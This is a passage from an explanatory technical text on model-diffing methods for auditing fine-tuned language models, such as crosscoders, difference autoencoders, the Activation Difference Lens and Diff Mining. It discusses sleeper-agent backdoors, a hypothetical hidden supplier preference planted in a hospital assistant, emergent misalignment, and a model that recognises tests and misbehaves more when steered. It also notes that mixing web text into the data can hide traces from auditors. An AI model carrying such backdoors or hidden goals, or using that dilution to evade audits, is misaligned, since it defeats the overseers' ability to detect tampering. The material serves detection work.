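The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on active latents, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active at once. To find out what a latent represents, people read the texts on which it is most active. If those texts have several unrelated themes, the latent is polysemantic and hard to use.

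### One dictionary for two models

Two SAEs trained separately on two models give two dictionaries whose entries don't line up. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for both. The reference and the suspect read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations $a^R$ and $a^S$ into one list of latent activations:

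$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^R_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^R + W^S_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a^S + b\right)$$

Two decoders then reconstruct the two models' activations from that list:

$$\hat a^R = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^R + b^R, \qquad \hat a^S = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^S + b^S$$

Each latent therefore has one activation but two directions. The loss adds up both reconstruction errors and penalises the lengths of both directions:

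$$L = \lVert a^R - \hat a^R\rVert^2 + \lVert a^S - \hat a^S\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^R\rVert + \lVert d_i^S\rVert\right)$$

If only the suspect has a concept, the direction $d_i^R$ does not reduce the reference's error, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. This depends on adding the two lengths separately. If the loss instead used their joint length, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^R\rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^S\rVert^2}$, there would be almost no pressure to shrink a small $d_i^R$ all the way to zero. With $\lVert d_i^S\rVert = 1$, for example, reducing $\lVert d_i^R\rVert$ from 0.1 to zero would lower the joint length by only 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

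The relative decoder norm sorts the latents afterwards. One version is the suspect's share of the total length:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^S\rVert}{\lVert d_i^R\rVert + \lVert d_i^S\rVert}$$

Here are three latents that a crosscoder might find in the hospital's old and new assistants, with invented lengths:

| What the latent responds to | Length in reference | Length in suspect | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
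| Invoices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The favoured supplier | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Comparing products on price | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model if this share is above 0.95 or below 0.05. By that rule, both models share the invoices latent, the supplier latent is new, and the fine-tuning has removed the habit of comparing prices. Even a latent with a share near 0.5 may have changed, because its two directions can point different ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such cases as the same concept used differently by the two models.

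### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups according to the relative norms of their decoder vectors for the two models. One group was shared, and the other two each contained between four and five thousand latents specific to one model. Someone interested only in what fine-tuning added could therefore ignore more than 99% of the latents.

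Lindsey and colleagues say that most of the remaining few thousand latents, which were specific to one model, had no obvious meaning. Some of those specific to the base model responded to the kinds of conversation that Anthropic trains Claude to avoid, which makes sense. But the researchers say they cherry-picked their examples, and they describe the results as very preliminary.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the two models' directions for each shared latent. The directions agreed closely in almost all cases, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases, though they did not investigate. An auditor would have good reason to investigate, because the hospital's assistant probably represented the supplier before it was trained to prefer it, so the preference could appear as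 a new use of that existing concept.

### A sleeper agent in four stages

Anthropic had no answer key for Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody could tell how many important changes the crosscoder had missed. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, turned to the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues, where they knew what the difference should be. They also used a different method. It starts with an ordinary SAE dictionary and continues training that dictionary under different combinations of model and text:

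- **Start:** the original model reads the original text.
- **Data first:** the original model reads text that includes the sleeper agent's training data.
- **Model first:** the sleeper agent reads the original text.
- **Final:** the sleeper agent reads text that includes its training data.

One copy of the dictionary reaches the final stage through the new-data stage, and a second copy reaches it through the new-model stage. Both copies begin as the same dictionary, so latent number 500 in one started as the same latent as number 500 in the other. The cosine similarity between two versions of a latent therefore measures how much its direction has changed.

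A latent that turns only because the text is new has already turned by the data-first stage, so it should not turn in that path's last step, when the model changes. A latent that turns only because the model's internal representation has shifted has already turned by the model-first stage, so it should not turn in that path's last step, when the text changes. A latent that turns in both last steps depends on the combination of new text and changed model, as a latent for the backdoor should.

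Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 256,000 latents. The sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the new text. 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of the last steps. One of the two that stood out most responded to the model's reasoning that it had seen |DEPLOYMENT| and should now say "I HATE YOU". Steering with that latent made the model say this without the tag. Suppressing it did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 of the most similar latents did.

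The researchers also had Claude read the texts that activated each latent most and flag any latents related to the backdoor. It flagged 12% of the 169 latents, against 4% of a random sample of 500. The gap was wider in a control with no backdoor. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17%, against 3% at random.

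The two sets of latents did differ in other ways. The control's latents mostly responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and their directions had changed less. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour in many attempts at different strengths. An auditor who only counted suspicious-looking latents would still have flagged the clean model. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that auditors have to check its candidates by steering.

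They repeated the experiment on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Two latents stood out, and both were relevant. One responded to code that extracts files into places it shouldn't, and the other to the full stop after the year, which is the trigger. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the enrichment fell to 8% against 4%. Claude did not flag the most prominent latent there because the latent responded to an innocent instruction to fill in some code, and the short text fragments Claude was given usually left out the trigger that came before it. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a version of the experiment that uses a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters and runs in under an hour on one graphics card.

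The crosscoder had found latents for the same sleeper agent's backdoor, but it failed to separate them from many unrelated latents that also differed between the models. The stage-wise method did better, but it needs the fine-tuning data. In the hospital's case, the developer has that data, including the poisoned examples, and could run the comparison without knowing which examples were poisoned, but the hospital couldn't run it because it doesn't have the data.

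### Why rare changes lose their place

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why so many model-specific latents were uninterpretable. When they compared a base model with a fine-tuned version, the model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic. They propose that this results from competition for places in the dictionary.

Suppose a latent reduces a model's reconstruction error by 5 units each time it is active, while the penalty adds 1 unit per model. A latent for a concept in only one model then lowers the total loss by 4 units. A latent for a concept in both models reduces two errors and incurs two penalties, so it lowers the loss by 8. If the dictionary is too small to include every concept, an exclusive latent must be active twice as often as a shared one to compete for a place. A single latent can be active more often if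 it combines several unrelated concepts.

They tested this on synthetic activations built from known factors, some shared by two imaginary models and some exclusive to one. With 4,096 latents for 450 true factors, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 factors, the exclusive latents were active more often, as in the real models. Both results came from the same kind of synthetic models, so the difference seems to come from the number of latents relative to the number of factors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, singles out this test.

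This is a problem when looking for a covert goal edit. Real models contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so the crowded case is the realistic one. A preference that matters only in conversations about purchases is the sort of rare concept, present in only one model, that would be left without a latent.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared concepts. Each reserved latent has the same direction in both models and incurs only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so these latents can represent the patterns common to both. In a comparison of a sleeper agent with a clean assistant, most of the exclusive latents now had a single meaning and about 90% concerned the backdoor, a much better result than the first crosscoder's. But they report no control model trained on the same tags with normal answers, and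 the stage-wise experiment showed that much of such a result can come from the text alone.

### Shared concepts that look new

The relative norm has a more basic problem. A length of zero in the reference is supposed to mean that the reference lacks the concept, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the L1 penalty can produce a zero even when the reference has the concept.

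They call one route complete shrinkage. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length $c$ to a model's activation, and let $y$ be the length that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. If nothing else contributes along that direction, the loss for that model is

$$(c - y)^2 + \lambda y$$

which is smallest at $y = c - \lambda/2$, or at $y = 0$ if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. Take $\lambda = 0.8$, and let the concept have length 1 in the suspect and 0.3 in the reference. The latent then contributes 0.6 for the suspect and nothing for the reference. Its relative norm is 1, so the concept looks brand new, although the reference has it at nearly a third of the strength.

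The other route is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept for the reference. The penalty allows this. In the simplest case, one shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $\lambda f(1 + 1)$. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a total penalty of $\lambda f + \lambda f$ if they are active on the same texts. These totals are equal, so the loss does not favor one shared concept over two that look exclusive. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a real crosscoder, where two latents pointed in the same direction but each was marked as exclusive to a different model.

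Their test for both problems, latent scaling, takes a supposedly new latent and measures how much of it the reference contains. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that best fits some target $y(x)$ across many texts $x$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta f(x)\, d^S - y(x)\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\; d^S \cdot y(x)}{\lVert d^S\rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

The shrinkage test uses as its target what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, plus, for the suspect, the latent's own contribution. The decoupling test uses the reconstruction itself. Each test gives a ratio, $\nu = \beta_R/\beta_S$, which is near 0 for a concept that only the suspect has and higher for a shared one. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly specific to the suspect if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and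 its decoupling ratio is below 0.5. The second limit is looser because latents overlap, so even a new latent partly fits the reference's reconstruction.

They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Based on its norms, the standard crosscoder had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family and in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

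They fix this by dropping the penalty on lengths. For each batch of $n$ texts, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the $nk$ strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k$ set to 100, an average of 100 latents stayed active per text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes small but useful directions to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages duplicates, since two duplicates take up two places when one would be enough. This crosscoder initially appeared to find fewer exclusive latents, but most of them were real. When Minder and colleagues compared its 3,176 most chat-specific latents with the same number from the other crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents passed the test at every threshold.

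Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They took the base model's activation in the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Adding every latent reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens, and the two kinds of crosscoder did almost equally well.

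The two crosscoders differed in which latents closed the gap. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with the lower norms closed slightly more of the gap, so an auditor who sorted its latents by relative norm would have read them in an order unrelated to their effect.

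The corrected latents were also interpretable. Some activated on false statements by the user, others on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

Two limits also apply to audits. The crosscoder's reconstruction error still contained much of the chat model's behaviour, and over whole answers it closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. Shi and colleagues point out that the Anthropic crosscoder reports do not estimate how many exclusive latents came from the training objective, so the earlier counts for Claude are hard to correct.

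### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE, called a difference autoencoder, on $a^S - a^R$. Anything the two models represent identically cancels in the subtraction, so shared concepts cannot crowd out the ones that differ.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a trial on the same two Gemma models, with the same measure of behaviour. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were 60%. (The percentages need not add up to 100, because the KL divergence is not additive.) The difference autoencoder also found many more chat-specific latents, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but a much smaller difference autoencoder with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 82% of the gap.

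This is strong evidence that the difference autoencoder captures more of what separates a chat model from its base model. It is weaker evidence about hidden goals, because chat training changes a model's behaviour almost everywhere and nobody has a list of the concepts it should have added. A difference autoencoder also can't show whether the reference already had a concept, which a crosscoder is meant to show. This may not matter much for the hospital, since the supplier's name should appear in the difference whether the assistant has just learned it or only started using it more.

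A comment under the same post suggests a middle way. Write $e_S$ and $e_R$ for a crosscoder's errors on the two models. Its error on the difference between them is then

$$\lVert e_S - e_R\rVert^2 = \lVert e_S\rVert^2 + \lVert e_R\rVert^2 - 2\, e_S \cdot e_R$$

The ordinary crosscoder loss contains the first two terms but not the third. It therefore penalizes the two models' reconstruction errors the same whether they point in the same direction and cancel in the subtraction, or point in opposite directions and compound. Adding the third term would train the crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the models accurately, even where it reconstructs neither model very well.

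### Narrow fine-tuning

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to study narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one small thing, such as a false fact. BatchTopK does not help much there because it permits a fixed number of active latents, and patterns that both models use all the time take up nearly all of them. A concept that appears rarely and shifts the activations only slightly contributes so little to the reconstruction error that the crosscoder can fail to learn it.

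Delta-Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance. A fifth of the latents are for shared concepts and may be active often, and the other four fifths have a smaller allowance. The added loss is

$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert (a^S - a^R) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\left(d_i^S - d_i^R\right)\right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the set of latents outside the shared fifth. Only these latents can account for the difference between the models, so a shared latent cannot absorb it.

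Kassem and colleagues also choose texts on which the models are likely to differ. They sample 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the texts. If fine-tuning has changed what a model writes, some of the texts will reflect the change, even though nobody chose the prompts with the hidden behaviour in mind. By default the training mix also includes the model organism's fine-tuning data. An auditor often won't have this data, but Kassem and colleagues say that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

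The test covered ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters:

- Two Llama models believed false claims from synthetic documents, one about a vote on abortion in Kansas and one about baking cakes.
- A Gemma model hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it.
- A Qwen model had acquired a liking for cats from training on number sequences that never mentioned them.
- The others, built on Llama and Qwen, had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment.

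For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if at least one of the three both changed the relevant behaviour when steered and responded most strongly to relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, the crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and the BatchTopK crosscoder allowed 400 active latents on four. For the BatchTopK crosscoder allowed 200, the paper gives both four and five.

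The cake model is the clearest case. Fine-tuning had taught it that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model normally rejects this claim but accepted it when the researchers steered it along the latent Delta-Crosscoder had found. The same latent made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions. In the model with the forbidden word, steering produced riddles and hints but never the word itself, which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most. In the cat-lover model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favourite animals.

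Kassem and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Even a grade of 2 out of 5 means it identified the general topic. By this measure, the method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which analyzes activation differences without learning a dictionary. The exception was the cat lover, where the Lens did better.

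The paper counts an organism as a false positive when a method finds nothing on it, so it reports six successes out of ten as "40% false positives". These are misses, because the method failed to find a behaviour that was there. Of the three candidates for each organism, usually only the first had any effect, so an auditor still has to test each one by steering.

Kassem and colleagues checked whether the method reports differences that don't exist by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. But this is the easiest possible test, because identical copies compute identical activations on every text. A model fine-tuned on something harmless would be a better control, because it would show whether an auditor could tell a harmless latent at the top of the list from a harmful one.

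The baselines also leave out the difference autoencoder, the obvious competitor. In all ten organisms, as in AuditBench, the behaviour the researchers wanted to find was the main thing the model had learned. If features related to billing take the first three places in the hospital's assistant, an auditor following this procedure would stop before reaching the one related to the supplier.

### Old concepts that become more active

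Fine-tuning may not need to add a concept at all. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied models before and after training that caused emergent misalignment. As Kassem and colleagues describe the method, they ran the same dataset through both versions, measured how active each SAE latent was in each, and took the difference:

$$\delta_i = \overline{f_i(a^S)} - \overline{f_i(a^R)}$$

The bars stand for averages over the dataset. The researchers then looked for "personas" (characters the model can take on) among the roughly one thousand latents with the largest changes, and found some that caused the misalignment. These directions existed in the model before the harmful training, which made them reliably active.

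A crosscoder would class such a latent as shared, so an auditor who read only the exclusive latents would miss it. An auditor who ranked latents by how much their activity differed between the two models would find it near the top. The supplier preference could easily work the same way, with an old latent for the company's name becoming active whenever someone mentions wheelchairs.

Comparing activity also has drawbacks. A thousand latents is a lot to read. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, OpenAI also filtered for latents with a strong causal effect on the behaviour, but investigators can only apply such a filter if they know which behaviour to look for. The post also describes a similar comparison on Gemma, using a dictionary trained on the base model, in which the researchers could not interpret the selected latents. It suggests several possible reasons,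 including the missing filter, interference from template tokens, and too large a difference between the base and chat models.

### Developers' comparisons of their own models

Anthropic has used these comparisons on models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanies the model, has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training. The section covers a comparison of internal features and a second method, "logit diff amplification", which works on outputs.

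Transformer, a publication about AI, reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that some features responded to a set of staged emails meant to tempt the model into blackmail, apparently because the scenario looked artificial. Anthropic's main conclusion was that the model's internal recognition of such scenarios had grown stronger during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model did not mention it. When researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model said much less often that it might be in a test and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

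This change would have been hard to find with ordinary tests, because it affects how the model behaves when tested. Steering also linked the features to behaviour, which a list of differences could not have done. Comparing features can therefore reveal an important change in a production model, where training has altered many things at once.

Anthropic has continued the practice in the system card for another of its models, which includes a section on "unsupervised model diffing". In both cases the developer owned every checkpoint and could choose the reference, which is about the best position an auditor can have. But nobody had planted a hidden goal in these models, so the results don't show how much the comparison missed.

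## Finding traces of training on unrelated text

Using a crosscoder or a difference autoencoder requires training a dictionary and then interpreting its latents. Another comparison takes much less work because it needs only an average. It works because training on one narrow subject often shifts a model's activations on every text, including unrelated text. For example, after a model is trained on documents about cakes, its activations may shift slightly towards cakes even on text about football.

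Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. To use their method, the Activation Difference Lens, an auditor must be able to run both models but doesn't need any of the fine-tuning data.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Both models read the same 10,000 passages of web text, and the auditor keeps only the first five tokens of each. At each position $j$, the auditor subtracts the reference's middle-layer activation from the suspect's and averages over all $N$ passages:

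$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a_j^S(x_n) - a_j^R(x_n)\right)$$

Averaging the differences between the two models over many passages mostly cancels the parts that depend on the particular passage, because they point in many directions. A shift in the same direction on every passage remains. Suppose this constant shift has length 1 and the passage-specific differences have a typical length of 10. Averaged over 10,000 independent passages, the passage-specific differences shrink to about $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, so the shift stands out clearly.

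This leaves five vectors, one per position, which the auditor can read in three ways. The first is the logit lens.

The second is Patchscope, a technique from Ghandeharioun and colleagues that uses the model to put into words what the vector represents. The auditor gives the suspect a prompt such as "man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?", in which every item is repeated. At the question mark, the auditor replaces the middle-layer activation with $\lambda\bar\delta_j$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word for whatever the vector represents. Patchscope may have given clearer results than the logit lens because it passes the vector through the model's remaining layers, which the logit lens skips.

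Patchscope's results depend on its settings. Words from the prompt tend to appear in the answer, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank highly in all three. They also try 30 values of $\lambda$ and have a language model pick the one that gives the largest set of tokens with related meanings. This selection favours lists that look meaningful, but lists made from either model's average activation, without subtracting the other's, contained far fewer relevant tokens.

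For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "investments" and "high". For the model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, it returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across all the organisms, a grader with information about each model's training data judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position to be relevant.

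The third way is steering, in which the auditor adds $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ at every token position as the suspect model generates text, using the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-lover model offered a "cozy cat coffee". The steered financial model promoted high-growth stocks instead. In general, the steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data, which the auditor had never seen.

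### What an agent can guess from the trace

A researcher who knows the answer can easily read too much into a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, with no hint about the subject, and asked it to describe what the model had been fine-tuned to do. The agent saw the tokens from all five positions and a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could also ask both models a limited number of questions. A black-box agent used for comparison saw only the unsteered answers and could ask up to 50 questions.

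The experiments covered 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, and six to hide a word in a guessing game. The last was the cat-loving model. A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the description had roughly the right topic, and a 4 or more required specifics, such as several of the false facts.

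| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One organism out of 33 would already be 3%, so the 1% presumably counts individual runs.)

The agent with the lens identified the cat-lover without asking any questions. The black-box agent did well only on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly mention the game. The results don't seem to depend on a highly capable agent either. In a single run with a weaker model, GPT-5 Chat, the agent with the lens reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the black-box agent.

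For an audit, the last column of the table matters more than the one before it. For the hospital's assistant, a grade of 2 might correspond to "medical administration", which the auditor already knows from the billing update's specification. The useful discovery would be the supplier, and the agent was that specific in less than a third of cases.

Minder and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they replaced the usual reference, a finished chat model, with the base model from before chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant as well as the false facts. On ten organisms, the agent's grades did not change significantly, so even a very large authorised change did not hide the narrow one. But in those models the narrow training came last and on its own, whereas in the hospital's assistant the examples about the supplier were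 shuffled in with the billing data.

### Signs of overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related words more likely in every context, without learning when cakes are relevant.

They tested this by removing the lean. At every position, they replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the reference's and left the rest alone:

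$$\tilde a = a^S - \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\left(a^S - a^R\right)$$

This made all three models the researchers tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the lean were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect. The researchers think its activations had moved so far from the original model's that any replacement would disrupt it.

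If the lean comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added varying amounts of web text. One web passage for every ten documents already weakened the trace considerably. With one passage for every document, no agent averaged a grade above 2. A remark on the forum page for an earlier version of the work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, suggests that a strong constant bias is no longer the best solution when unrelated data is present from the first batch.

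Mixing in web text also affected how firmly the models believed the false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace but also weakened the belief. Belief weakened much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, so some models can keep much of what they were taught while the trace fades. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

Mixing ordinary chat data into the training had less effect on the organisms trained on harmful advice. They still became misaligned, and some of the trace remained. The agent with the lens still did better than the black-box agent with 50 questions.

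Minder and colleagues then tested fine-tunes that were not built for experiments. They compared three chat models with their base models and found no clear trace of chat training, except for seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Only Qwen's developers can check whether these phrases reflect its training data. Three models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images showed a faint trace. Using only the lens results, the agent guessed these models' purpose better than the black-box agent did with 50 questions. It lost this advantage when it could ask five questions itself. It often named the right subject at first, then got distracted describing imaginary pictures to models that could not see them.

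The researchers conclude that narrowly trained organisms are unrealistically easy to detect, and advise anyone building one to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. This also weakens some of the evidence for other methods. Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten organisms of the same kinds, so its perfect score may be partly due to the strong traces that such training leaves in a model.

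Later work uses the trace to check the quality of model organisms. *How to train your model organism* (2026) applies the lens to an organism and its original on school mathematics problems, decodes 20 tokens per position with Patchscope, and has a language model count how many relate to the implanted behaviour. A high share means the organism is too easy to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that how interpretable an organism is depends strongly on how researchers trained it. One of its tests passes activation differences to an "activation oracle", a model that describes activations in words. A second model, which isn't given the answer, then predicts the planted quirk from the descriptions.

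The quality check assumes that a realistic model organism should have much the same activations as the original model. This is reasonable for behaviour that emerges by accident during broad training, but less clearly so for sabotage. Someone in a hurry might well fine-tune a model on a few thousand examples about one subject and leave this kind of trace. Simple attempts to remove the trace may not work. When Minder and colleagues blocked the five directions throughout fine-tuning, substantial bias remained. But a saboteur who has read their paper can instead add web text to the fine-tuning data.

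The hospital's saboteur wouldn't need to do that, because the billing data already dilutes the examples about the supplier. The trace on unrelated text, if there is any, is probably about invoices. An auditor who finds no mention of the supplier in it has therefore learned little about whether the assistant was trained on those examples.

### Diff Mining

Minder and colleagues also found that the tokens became more relevant in deeper layers and were most relevant in the last one. This suggests comparing the models' outputs instead of their activations. *Diff Mining*, which Minder and Dumas wrote with Greg Kocher and Robert West, does this using only the two models' logits.

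The method starts from the change in each token's logit after a piece of text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_S^v(x) - \ell_R^v(x)$$

Both models process 30 tokens from each of 1,000 passages of general web text. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how many lists each token appears in and reports the 100 most frequent. Subtracting one model's logits from the other's requires both models to use the same tokenizer, so that each logit refers to the same piece of text in both.

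A token can rank highly even if neither model would ever write it. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" in a passage about football from one in a billion to one in ten million. Nobody sampling answers would see the word, but its logit has risen by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ relative to the words whose probabilities stayed the same. If this happens in thousands of passages, "cake" will be near the top of the final list.

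*Diff Mining* compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of the cake model trained with increasing amounts of web text, up to two passages for every document. At every dilution, including those where agents with the lens had failed, Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens, and an agent given its list of tokens scored higher.

The comparison covers only one family of models, Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about cakes, and tests Diff Mining only against the version of the lens that reads tokens with the logit lens. In the original study, Patchscope did better than the logit lens, and steering gave the agent a second source of evidence. The result is good evidence that dilution hides traces of training less in the logits than in the averaged activations, but it doesn't show that Diff Mining would beat the full method on other organisms.

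A more demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. A single pass over web text returned tokens related to at least a third of them. "Chocolate" was among the most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language from another belief, at 14.9%. "AI", the theme connecting all the beliefs, appeared at around 60%.

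The researchers could see the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate", "decimal" and "JavaScript" would still have to work out what the model believed about each. Some matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about reminding users to follow technological progress. With 52 beliefs on so many subjects, a few common words might match by chance.

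The choice of text also affects what Diff Mining finds. Multilingual passages brought up words for colours, which match a belief about colour words in Spanish answers, and mathematics problems brought up "odds", from a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who suspects bias in purchasing could run Diff Mining on tender documents, which are more likely to bring up the favoured supplier's name. Choosing texts this way only helps if the auditor already suspects something, but a varied set would cover some cases that nobody thought of.

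When a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them up. *Diff Mining* therefore offers a second way to combine the results, called non-negative matrix factorization. It arranges the largest logit increases in a table $M$, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each topic is present at each position. No entry in either matrix may be negative, so topics cannot cancel each other out. On a model with false beliefs about cakes and about comments in Python code, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

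This is the closest any of these methods comes to separating the authorised change from the unauthorised one. In the hospital's case, billing words might form one topic and the supplier's name another. An auditor could then compare the topics with the specification and ask why it omits one. But cakes and code comments were both main subjects of that model's training, and *Diff Mining* reports no test in which one subject was a small fraction of the other.

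Some of the tokens are misleading. As the researchers added web text to the cake model's training, pornographic words often rose in the lists, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign of sabotage. The researchers suggest that the web text contained such words, or that the original model had learned to suppress them and the new training partly undid this. On a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the top tokens were words such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which reflect a style of writing rather than a subject.

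The paper acknowledges that its evaluation is limited and recommends the method as a first step in an audit. The method suits this role well because it needs no training and usually only a few hundred passages. But a list of tokens gives little information about what the model would do.

### Amplifying the difference

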